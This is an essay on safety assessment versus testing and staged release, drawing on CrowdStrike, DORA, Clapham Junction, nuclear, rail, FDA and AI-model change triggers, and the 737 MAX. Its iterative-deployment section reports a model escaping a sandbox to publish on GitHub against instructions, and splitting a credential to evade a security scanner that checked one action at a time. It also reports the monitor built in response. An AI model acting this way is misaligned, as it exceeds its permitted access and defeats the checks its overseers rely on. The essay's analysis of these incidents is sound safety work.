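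CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. That was fairly quick, but by then the file had gone to every Windows machine that was online and running a recent version of the sensor. A staged release would have suited this fault well, because the affected machines crashed soon after they received the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those machines first and waited, about 80,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8 million.

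CrowdStrike cited the March test, its trust in the validator and the good record of the earlier rules as reasons for its confidence. But none of those rules had used the 21st field, so their record was little help in judging the new one. The validator wasn't an independent check, because it relied on the same definition as the people who wrote the rule, and that definition didn't match the program. A reviewer could have found the mismatch by comparing the definition with the program on paper, and CrowdStrike has since automated that comparison. The outage is therefore weak evidence against assessment and much better evidence that a company should plan for its checks to fail.

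Reversing the release was also only a partial remedy. It protected computers that had not yet received the file, but those that had crashed stayed down until someone repaired them. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% as many of its Windows sensors were online as in the week before the update.

Staging has a drawback here too. Customers want these rules quickly because attackers are already using the new methods, and most customers go without the new protection during the wait between stages. CrowdStrike now stages the rules anyway and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

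### Approval boards and failure rates

After a bad release, managers often add an approval step. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined whether such steps help. Almost 1,000 people working in or close to software development answered questions about their main application. They reported how often their organisation released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, and how long it took to restore service after a failure. They also estimated the change failure rate, the percentage of changes that degraded the service and needed a repair.

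DORA used these answers to sort respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers. Low performers typically put their failure rate at 46–60%, and the other three groups at 0–15%. DORA also asked how changes were approved. Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

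That figure is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Three of the four measures concern speed, so an approval step that only caused delay would still push an organisation towards the bottom group. More relevantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with lower failure rates. It did find support for an indirect effect, in which more approvals slow the process, teams save up changes for larger and less frequent releases, and those releases fail more often.

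All of this evidence is correlational. DORA questioned each person only once, so it can't tell whether the approvals or the failures came first. It notes that organisations often add approvals in response to problems, so a bad record may have led to the approval board. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse. DORA suspects both their heavy procedures and their tightly connected software, but the two are hard to separate in a survey. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign approval boards to some teams, and DORA says that companies won't sacrifice profits to serve as a control group.

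The sample is also biased, because DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the questionnaire on. DORA acknowledges that most respondents probably came from organisations already familiar with the methods it was studying. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates. In those rates, a brief slowdown counts as much as an outage that closes a hospital, so an approval board that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly change them.

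DORA's preferred alternative to approval boards still includes human judgement before release, because a colleague on the same team reviews every change, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* objects to boards on the grounds that people so far removed from a change might not understand its implications. That is a reasonable complaint about a committee that approves fifty changes in an afternoon, but it applies much less to a HAZOP, where people who know the plant work through the drawing together. The survey didn't cover reviews of that kind.

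The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, also found higher success rates at financial firms that made smaller, more frequent releases.

DORA's later work complicates the argument for speed. In June and July 2025 it surveyed nearly 5,000 people about their use of AI tools at work. Those who used and trusted AI more reported releasing more changes, but also more instability, meaning failed changes and unplanned releases to repair them. DORA found no evidence that heavier AI use weakened the link between instability and its usual harms, such as worse products and staff burnout. This is another survey, with similar limits, but it counts against the idea that failures matter less if a team can fix them within minutes.

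Google Cloud (2025) argues that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. By 2026 DORA was warning that testing and change approval could become bottlenecks once developers produce code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article on a DORA report about the returns from AI tools. Teams facing these bottlenecks will be tempted to cut both testing and approval.

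### A loose wire at Clapham Junction

An older argument for testing, from safety engineers, is that work can be done badly even when the plan is sound. On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in south London, then hit a third train on the next track. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. The official inquiry traced it to a single wire (Hidden, 1989, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*).

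British Rail was replacing the signalling on the lines into Waterloo. The system detected trains with track circuits, electrical circuits that run through the rails. When a train entered a section, it changed the state of a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the signal behind the train turned red to stop the next one. The new arrangement made one old wire redundant. Staff should have disconnected it at both ends, but on 27 November they disconnected only one and left that end loose near its old terminal.

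Two weeks later, on 11 December, workers doing another job nearby accidentally moved the wire, so that its bare end touched the terminal and fed current past the relay. From then on, the signal did not turn red when a train was in that section, and the crash happened the next morning. Hansard (1989), the record of debates in Parliament, gives the 11 December date in the minister's summary of the inquiry.

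A reviewer reading this part of the plan on 26 November would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was made in carrying out the work. The minister told Parliament that the fault "could and should have been discovered through routine checks", but nobody checked the wiring. Hidden called his chapter on the testing "the failure of 'the last defence'".

Only the right kind of test would have found the loose wire. BTW Media points out that a functional test, in which someone operates the system to see whether it responds, can pass while a loose wire isn't touching anything. To find the wire, a tester has to count the connections at each terminal and compare them with the drawing. On 27 November, a tester who only operated the signal might well have passed it. Watching the signal in service wouldn't have helped much either, since the loose wire was harmless for two weeks and then caused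 a fatal crash within about a day. Clapham therefore supports careful testing but gives little support to relying on observation in use.

A good assessor could have required the wire count before the job began and named someone who hadn't done the wiring to carry it out, but this would have helped only if that person then did it. Decades later, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch found similar weaknesses behind another accident on the same lines. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), it reported that the project team had decided to secure a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, in the correct position, but nobody did so. It also found that Network Rail and some of its contractors hadn't properly managed the competence of the people who designed, tested and commissioned the signalling, and it feared that the industry was forgetting the lessons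 of Clapham.

### Iterative deployment of AI models

AI developers call their version of staged release "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

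One came up when a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on submitting when they met such restrictions. This one worked for an hour until it found a vulnerability, then published the entry.

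In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access credential in the code. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and had the program reassemble them as it ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's safeguards had mostly checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

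OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can halt a session. It then replayed earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and restored limited access.

OpenAI concludes from this that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to learn some of it from limited use. The examples fit that claim, since a ten-minute test can't reveal what a model does after an hour of being blocked. But the account comes from the company that built the model, and it omits how many sessions took place and how many went wrong. It's also unclear how much an assessor could have foreseen. Nobody was likely to predict which hole in the sandbox the model would find, but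 it seems fairly natural to guess that a more persistent model would push harder against its restrictions. OpenAI could have used that guess to design longer tests before giving staff access.

The contest entry also shows how quickly it can become too late to undo an action. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it. This did little harm because the entry revealed only a better way to train a small model, but a password or instructions for an attack would have been just as hard to recall.

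If a faulty update crashes only the machine that receives it, sending it to 1% of machines limits the harm to those machines. But an AI model that can get out of its sandbox may affect people who have never used it, so restricting the number of authorised users doesn't limit how many people it affects. METR's warning that models can be dangerous while they are still inside the company also applies to the first, limited stage of a rollout.

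### When the first failure is one too many

The main objection to testing and watching is that some harm can't be undone. In the earlier example, staging reduced the number of harmful uses from 10,000 to four. Most people would accept four lost hours of work to find the fault, but if the harm is death, a company that planned to find faults this way would be experimenting on the first four people.

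Many systems can't be changed in stages. The operators at Anacortes had one coke drum to open, and they couldn't open a small part of it first as a trial. A newly wired signal likewise protects either all the trains that pass it or none of them.

Supporters reply that engineers can often arrange for the first failure to happen where it does little damage. They can pressurise a relief valve on a workshop bench, run control software against a simulator, or send an empty train past a new signal. This is good practice, and it would have caught some of the faults described so far. But someone still has to judge whether the trial resembles real use, as with the laboratory sample in Baltimore.

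Another reply is that assessors miss faults too, as CrowdStrike's validator did. When they do, the people exposed are better off if the change goes out in stages and someone is watching it. This is a sound reason to add staging to an assessment, but not to drop the assessment.

Supporters make a stronger argument when they point out that a slow approval process also delays urgent repairs. To avoid the delay, companies often let urgent changes skip the normal process, so the changes made under the most pressure get the fewest checks. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too.

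The supporters mostly concede the argument about irreversible harm. OpenAI still calls evaluation before deployment essential. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that need it. It advises teams to flag high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. It doesn't say how to recognise one, though, and CrowdStrike's riskiest update of the year was a small file of a kind the company had sent out many times before.

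## The case for sorting changes by risk

DORA gives no rule for recognising a high-risk change, and a third group tries to supply one. Their quick screen checks changes against a written trigger, and only those that meet it get a full assessment. The rest go ahead under tests that the people responsible have agreed in advance.

Their argument starts from the shortage of people who can do a good assessment. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 changes a year, 10 of them dangerous, and has 3,000 hours of expert time to assess them. If the experts spend three hours on each change, they might recognise six of the ten dangers. They could instead spend an hour screening each change, then 40 hours assessing each of the 50 that look worst. If a 40-hour assessment finds a danger nine times out of ten, this method finds more dangers only when the screen sends at least seven of the ten dangerous changes for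 assessment. The figures are invented, but the same trade-off exists wherever expert time is limited, so much depends on how the trigger works.

### Eight questions about a reactor

The operator of an American reactor may change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC first, as long as the change stays within the limits of the federal regulation *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR). The operator first decides whether the proposal counts as a change, which it does if it affects what the equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

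The operator then compares the change with the final safety analysis report, a document that describes the plant and analyses the accidents it has to withstand. If the technical specifications need amending, the operator must get the NRC's approval. The operator must also get approval if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
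2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover
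7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
8. depart from the method of calculation used in the report.

An operator might replace the old analogue controllers on two emergency pumps with digital ones. Each new controller breaks down less often than the old one, but both run the same software, so a single programming error could stop both pumps at once. If the report covers only the failure of one pump at a time, losing both together is a new result, and the operator has to ask the NRC for approval. The cost of the controllers and the number of parts replaced don't affect whether it has to ask.

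The operator answers all eight questions itself. It must write down why the change doesn't need approval, keep the record, and send the NRC a brief description of its changes at least every 24 months. If it sorts a change wrongly, the NRC may not find out until long after the work is finished. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California used this rule for replacement steam generators that later wore out early.

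An operator can also avoid the questions by calling the work something else. In *Resolution Status of NRC Nov. 3 Comments on Draft NEI 96-07*, Pietrangelo records that the NRC objected to letting operators skip an evaluation by labeling the job maintenance when they add new loads to a safety bus, a shared electrical connection that supplies safety equipment.

Under the older wording of the trigger, operators needed approval for an "unreviewed safety question", and they applied the criteria inconsistently. NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to drop that term and allow minimal increases in risk. The current text dates from that revision. "Minimal" is also vague, but the revision allowed operators to make changes with a trivial effect on risk without waiting for approval.

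The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package proposed in July 2026, would let operators use calculated risk to decide what counts as minimal. An operator could answer the questions about how often accidents and malfunctions happen using the calculated change in core damage frequency and in the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would have to have already accepted the model for another purpose. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. The remaining questions would still apply, including those about new types of accident. This is important because the calculated risk doesn't include failures that nobody has put in the model.

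Another amendment would loosen the restriction on methods of calculation. The NRC argues that computer models have improved greatly since the original reports, yet operators need approval to use a better one. The amendment would let operators switch without asking, provided the NRC had approved their programme for checking models. The NRC would then review how an operator establishes that a model is credible, instead of reviewing each model.

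Small increases in risk can still add up. The NRC's general guide to risk-based decisions treats a rise in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. If an operator used that limit, 15 changes that each added 0.9 in a million could all pass, because under the existing rule the operator compares each new change with a safety report that already includes the previous ones. Together, the changes would add 13.5 in a million, about two-thirds of the earlier example's baseline of 20 in a million.

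The NRC took comments on the package until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The commission has since finalised a separate rule about reusing data from government reactor projects, which it called its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports that commissioner Bradley Crowell worried at a May hearing about the loss of the agency's most experienced staff. That loss would matter more if operators sorted more of the changes themselves, because someone at the NRC has to be able to recognise when a change has been sorted wrongly.

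### A railway's six criteria

European railways use a broader test, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lays down for technical, operational and some organisational changes. The company proposing the change first considers whether it affects safety. If it does, and the country has no rule of its own for the purpose, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant", based on six criteria:

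- the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safeguards outside it
- how new the change is, both to the industry and to the company
- how complex it is
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it throughout its life and intervene
- whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system
- the combined effect of this and other recent changes that nobody judged significant.

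If the change is significant, the company must carry out a full risk management process and appoint an independent assessor. If not, it only has to document the reasons for its decision, although it still has a general duty to run the railway safely.

The criteria on monitoring and reversal identify changes that don't suit a staged release. The criterion about recent changes addresses the problem of many small increases in risk, if the company keeps track of them.

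Novelty depends partly on the company, so the same equipment can be new to one company and familiar to another. A railway fitting LED signal lamps for the first time has little idea how its staff will install them or how they will fail in bad weather, even if the lamps are a proven product. Another railway that has used them for ten years may reasonably treat the next batch as routine.

The independent assessor also looks at how the company applies its safety and quality processes during the work. At Clapham, such an assessor might have noticed that nobody was counting the wires. However, the company doing the work usually appoints the assessor, who can belong to the same organisation as long as they are independent and competent.

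The European Commission gives no weights or pass mark for the six criteria. Two experts could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about the result, for example if a change is simple and reversible but has a terrible worst case. A points system would be more consistent, but it would let five low-risk scores outweigh one high-risk score. Companies can avoid that by treating certain answers, such as a credible accident with many deaths, as enough on their own to decide the result.

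### Agreeing the tests in advance

Some products change so often, and in such similar ways, that even a short review each time becomes a burden. For example, the manufacturer of an AI program that looks for fractures in X-rays may want to retrain it every few months on images from more hospitals. US manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to the FDA when they significantly modify a device, but McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains how a change plan agreed in advance can spare them from doing so every time.

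The FDA drafted its advice on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and issued a later version in August 2025. Plans are optional, but the FDA says each one should contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the authorised plan becomes part of the manufacturer's permission to sell the device.

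For the fracture program, the plan might allow retraining on images of adults taken with new scanners of a type already on the market. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of the fractures for each make of scanner, in a set of images that the developers never train on. The manufacturer can release the new version if it passes, and otherwise the old version stays in use. The plan doesn't cover extending the program to children, so the manufacturer may have to go back to the FDA for that change. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that the 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

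This arrangement combines the other two positions. The FDA assesses a family of changes before the manufacturer makes any of them, and then each new version has to pass a test. The arrangement also prevents the manufacturer from choosing an easier test after seeing disappointing results.

But the people who write the plan have to foresee what could go wrong. If they forget to test each make of scanner separately, a version that does badly on one of them could still pass on its average score. The size of the test matters too. If the program finds 184 of 200 fractures, it scores exactly 92%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 95%.

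CrowdStrike had something like a pre-agreed plan for its detection rules, though no regulator had approved it. A better plan would have limited routine releases to the fields the company had tested.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Once the duties for these systems apply, a provider must check that a system meets the Act's requirements, through a process called a conformity assessment, before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

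Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The main difference from the American plan is that the FDA has to authorise a medical device plan, while providers of many high-risk AI systems may carry out the conformity assessment themselves, including the part that covers which future changes are acceptable.

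### Triggers for general-purpose AI

Changes to a general-purpose model are harder to sort by risk because the model has no single intended purpose. The same model may write advertisements, repair software and answer questions about chemistry, so a plan can't list every use that a modification might affect.

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's legal duties. The company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a substitute based on the AI Act's thresholds. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

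California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, has a less precise trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain publicly how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt the model).

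OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, focuses on whether the earlier reasons for accepting a model's risk still hold. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will complete a risk assessment and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

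Including integrations is sensible because a model might become more dangerous without any change to its weights, for instance if it gets access to email or a company's servers. But much of the wording leaves OpenAI free to decide. The company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, such as when it releases an updated model, to see whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. The document has no separate definition of a substantial modification for California.

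OpenAI's other policy bases its safeguards on how capable a model is, regardless of which change made it that capable. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up.

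In 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used compute and time to decide when to reassess their models. Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold since the last one, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these policies.

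| Rule or policy | What triggers the fuller process | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 10 CFR 50.59 | A yes to any of the eight questions, or a change to the technical specifications | Gets the NRC's approval before making the change |
| European railways, Regulation 402/2013 | Expert judgement on six criteria that the change is significant | Carries out the full risk process and appoints an independent assessor |
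| FDA rules for AI-enabled devices | A significant modification that an authorised plan doesn't cover | Makes a new submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Repeats the conformity assessment |
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | A modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute | Takes on a provider's duties for the modification |
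| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publishes a transparency report by the time of release |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Completes a risk assessment and updates its report as appropriate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Puts safeguards in place before release or, for Critical, during development too |
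| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Carries out a full assessment |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Evaluates the model for dangerous capabilities |

In every row, the company making the change is the first to judge whether it has crossed the trigger.

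### One fine-tune, two answers

A compute threshold and a capability trigger can give opposite answers about the same change. Suppose a company takes a general-purpose model with 100 billion weights, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and fine-tunes it on laboratory records. The records come to 200 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the fine-tune needs:

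6 × 100 billion × 200 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The European Commission's threshold for this model is a third of the original compute, or 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tune used about 1/80,000 of that, so the company doesn't become a provider of the model.

Suppose the modified model can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon, which the original couldn't do. If OpenAI had made the same change to one of its own models, its governance framework would call for a new risk assessment regardless of how much compute the further training used, because the training had materially changed the model's capabilities.

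The disagreement can also go the other way. A company might train the model on 20 trillion tokens of text in languages it handled badly before. This would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the European threshold, but it might add no dangerous ability. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its earlier assessment still held.

The Commission's threshold has a narrower purpose than OpenAI's trigger. It is used to determine who should have a provider's legal duties, and a low threshold would impose them on thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless uses. A company that builds its fine-tuned model into a high-risk system must also follow the AI Act's separate rules for such systems. Even so, a small fine-tune that makes a model dangerous may not trigger any new assessment under the threshold.

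The threshold does have one practical advantage, because a company can calculate the compute before it starts training. OpenAI usually has to train and test the model to find out whether its capabilities have changed, so OpenAI's trigger can stop a release. A developer who wanted to screen the training itself would have to forecast the result, as METR recommends.

### More authority for MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX is a difficult case for people who favour sorting, because aviation already had a system for classifying hazards and deciding which changes needed more analysis. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor.

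Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. This affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. In the original design, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

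During development, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. Air exerts less force on a slow-moving aircraft, so the stabiliser had to move further, and engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force. From then on, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS. If the pilots brought the nose back up with the electric trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

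Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It didn't fully redo the hazard assessment after giving MCAS more authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, later said that the change hadn't triggered another safety assessment because it didn't affect flight at higher cruise speeds, which engineers considered the most critical phase. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS.

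Defenders of sorting can fairly say that people applied the trigger badly. The new limit was more than four times the old one, and a single sensor could now set off an action that had previously required two separate signs of trouble. An assessor using the European railway criteria would have had good reason to call the change significant if they took the loss of an aircraft as the credible worst case. An engineer working through the nuclear questions would probably have flagged the change at the one about making a malfunction more likely. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever someone removed a safeguard would also have covered the change.

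Critics answer that the FAA's explanation shows how a trigger fails in practice. The engineers had reason to think the low-speed version was less serious, since pilots often need larger control movements at low speed. A screen is quick because it relies on earlier analysis, which in this case had directed the engineers' attention to high-speed flight. To answer the screening question correctly, they would already have needed to understand much of what a full assessment was supposed to teach them.

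Critics also say the size of a change is a poor guide to its hazard. A simple measure of size might have flagged MCAS's increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which should have been a warning. But dropping the g-force condition made the function simpler, and a reviewer counting lines of code or new parts could easily have passed it. The extra valve in IChemE's heat-exchanger accident and the CrowdStrike file were also small changes. This objection is weak against the nuclear questions and the railway criteria, which are mainly about consequences. It is much stronger against a compute threshold that regulators use as a measure of danger.

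A full reassessment might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes either. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended activation hadn't reproduced the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off in the cockpit. A team that repeated the assessment with the same belief about how pilots would react could have reached the same classification. It would have been more likely to reach a different one if it had traced a single wrong sensor reading through to everything the pilots would see and hear.

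## How to measure what an assessment adds to testing

Nobody knows whether a full reassessment of MCAS would have revealed its danger, and most claims about what assessments catch involve similar guesswork. Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if we knew what share of the hazards missed by testing would be caught by an assessment. A share near zero would mean that the assessment mostly repeats the test's work, while a high share would mean that a company relying on testing alone leaves in hazards it could have found by analysis. The hazards missed by testing include those that exist only while the change is being made, since a test afterwards misses all of them.

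This share can be very different from the assessment's overall success rate. An assessor who finds 80 hazards out of 100 adds nothing if the tests would have found the same 80.

Michael Fagan's 1976 study of an IBM system was the first to measure how well people find defects by reading software. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), reviewers found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests found 8, so the reviewers found 82% of the total. That percentage doesn't show how much review added to testing, because people normally review code before they test it, and the tests would probably have found some of the 38 anyway. The total also leaves out any defect that neither method found.

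### When both methods miss the same hazard

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how two methods combine. They start with a single fault, which each method has some chance of missing. If assessors miss a particular hazard half the time, testers miss it a tenth of the time and the two work separately, both will miss it one time in twenty. Averaged over many hazards, the result is:

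chance that both miss = (assessment's average miss rate × test's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance shows whether the same hazards are hard for both methods. For each hazard, an analyst subtracts the assessment's average miss rate from its miss rate for that hazard, does the same for the test, and multiplies the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products over all the hazards. It is positive if assessors and testers tend to miss the same hazards, and negative if each method tends to catch what the other misses.

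Suppose there are only two hazards, and each method always finds one and misses the other. Each method has an average miss rate of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that both miss a hazard. The true figure is 50% if they miss the same hazard and zero if they miss different ones.

Dividing by the test's miss rate gives the share:

share of the test's misses that the assessment catches = assessment's average catch rate − (covariance ÷ test's average miss rate)

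The share therefore equals the assessment's ordinary catch rate only when the covariance is zero.

A company could also spend the money on a second round of the same testing. Faults that were hard to find in the first round will be hard to find in the second, so the covariance can't be negative. Littlewood and colleagues show that repeating a method gives worse results than two independent attempts would, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Two different methods can do better than independent attempts.

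### Three assessments of the same 100 changes

In an invented example, a plant makes 100 hazardous changes. In 80 of them, the hazard is visible in normal use, and the tests miss 8 of these (10%). In the other 20, the hazard appears only in a rare event, such as a major fire that a relief valve is too small to handle. The tests miss 19 of these (95%), so testing alone misses 27 hazards.

Now suppose the plant adds an assessment that misses half of the visible hazards and 40% of the rare ones. The number that both methods miss is:

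(80 × 0.5 × 0.1) + (20 × 0.4 × 0.95) = 4 + 7.6 = 11.6

The assessment catches 15.4 of the 27 hazards that the tests would miss, or 57%. If it instead misses 90% of the rare hazards, both methods miss 21.1 of the 27, and the share that the assessment catches falls to 22%.

| Assessment | Hazards it finds out of 100 | Covariance | Hazards that both methods miss | Share of the test's misses that it catches |
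|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half the visible hazards and 60% of the rare ones | 52 | −0.014 | 11.6 | 57% |
| Finds half the visible hazards and 10% of the rare ones | 42 | +0.054 | 21.1 | 22% |
| Finds all the visible hazards and 10% of the rare ones | 82 | +0.122 | 17.1 | 37% |

The assessors in the bottom row find 82 hazards, compared with 52 in the top row, but they find fewer of the hazards that the tests miss. The tests miss 27 hazards, 19 of them rare, and the bottom-row assessors find few of these rare ones. They mainly find hazards among the 80 visible ones, most of which the tests would have found anyway. The overlap between the two methods therefore matters more than either method's average score.

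Counting hazards also treats them all as equally serious. In a second version of the model, Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. For a safety-relevant system, the weight should also reflect the amount of harm. If each rare hazard in the example had ten times the weight of a visible one, the share would be 60% in the top row and 12% in the second.

The model assumes that for any given hazard, assessors and testers succeed or fail independently. In practice, assessors often tell testers where to look, as the FDA wants for regression tests. The tests then find more hazards, and the formula credits the tests with hazards they would have missed without the assessors' advice. Assessors and testers may also rely on the same wrong document, as CrowdStrike's validator and rule writers did, and then both will miss a hazard more often than the formula predicts.

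### Faults planted in signalling programs

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers had visited signalling contractors and collected real faults, then planted eight in each of two simulated programs. They recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check the code by reading it and half to test it by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

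On average a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, the researchers estimated what pairs of people would miss:

| Who looks for the faults | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One tester | 48.3% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| Two checkers | 24.4% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% |

These figures imply that a checker catches about 61% of what a tester misses. A second tester would catch about 37%, so having another person look accounts for much of the benefit, and using a better and different method accounts for the rest. The covariance was slightly negative, at −0.017, because checkers and testers tended to find different faults hard. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of checkers missed.

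Four of the faults were in the code for labels that describe a train's route over sections of track. Checkers missed these faults 70% of the time, compared with 29% for testers. The researchers had seen signalling engineers make mistakes both when writing such labels and when checking a colleague's. If half the faults in a new program were of this type, a checker would catch only an estimated 54% of what a tester missed. A second tester would then do about as well as a checker, although this method overestimates the benefit of repeated testing. The share of missed faults that a checker catches therefore depends on which faults are present, and a company can't assume that a figure from one type of change applies to another.

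Nobody in the experiment both checked and tested, so the 61% also depends on the assumption of independence and is not a count of faults that the same pair of people missed. The participants were students, and the researchers planted only faults that either method could in principle find, which excludes hazards that no practical test would reveal. The checkers read finished code, whereas someone assessing a change to a chemical plant has only a plan. The experiment shows that the share can be measured, but it gives little indication of how large the share would be in a chemical plant.

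Other experiments have given conflicting results on which method is better alone. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), 42 students and 32 professional programmers looked for 34 faults in four small programs. Each person used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out from the code what the program did and compared that with its specification. In functional testing, they chose test cases from the specification, and in structural testing, they chose cases that would run every line.

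The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading the code than by testing, although they had mostly used functional testing in their jobs. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing. Readers found more faults in the connections between parts of a program, and functional testers found more in the logic that decides which instruction runs next.

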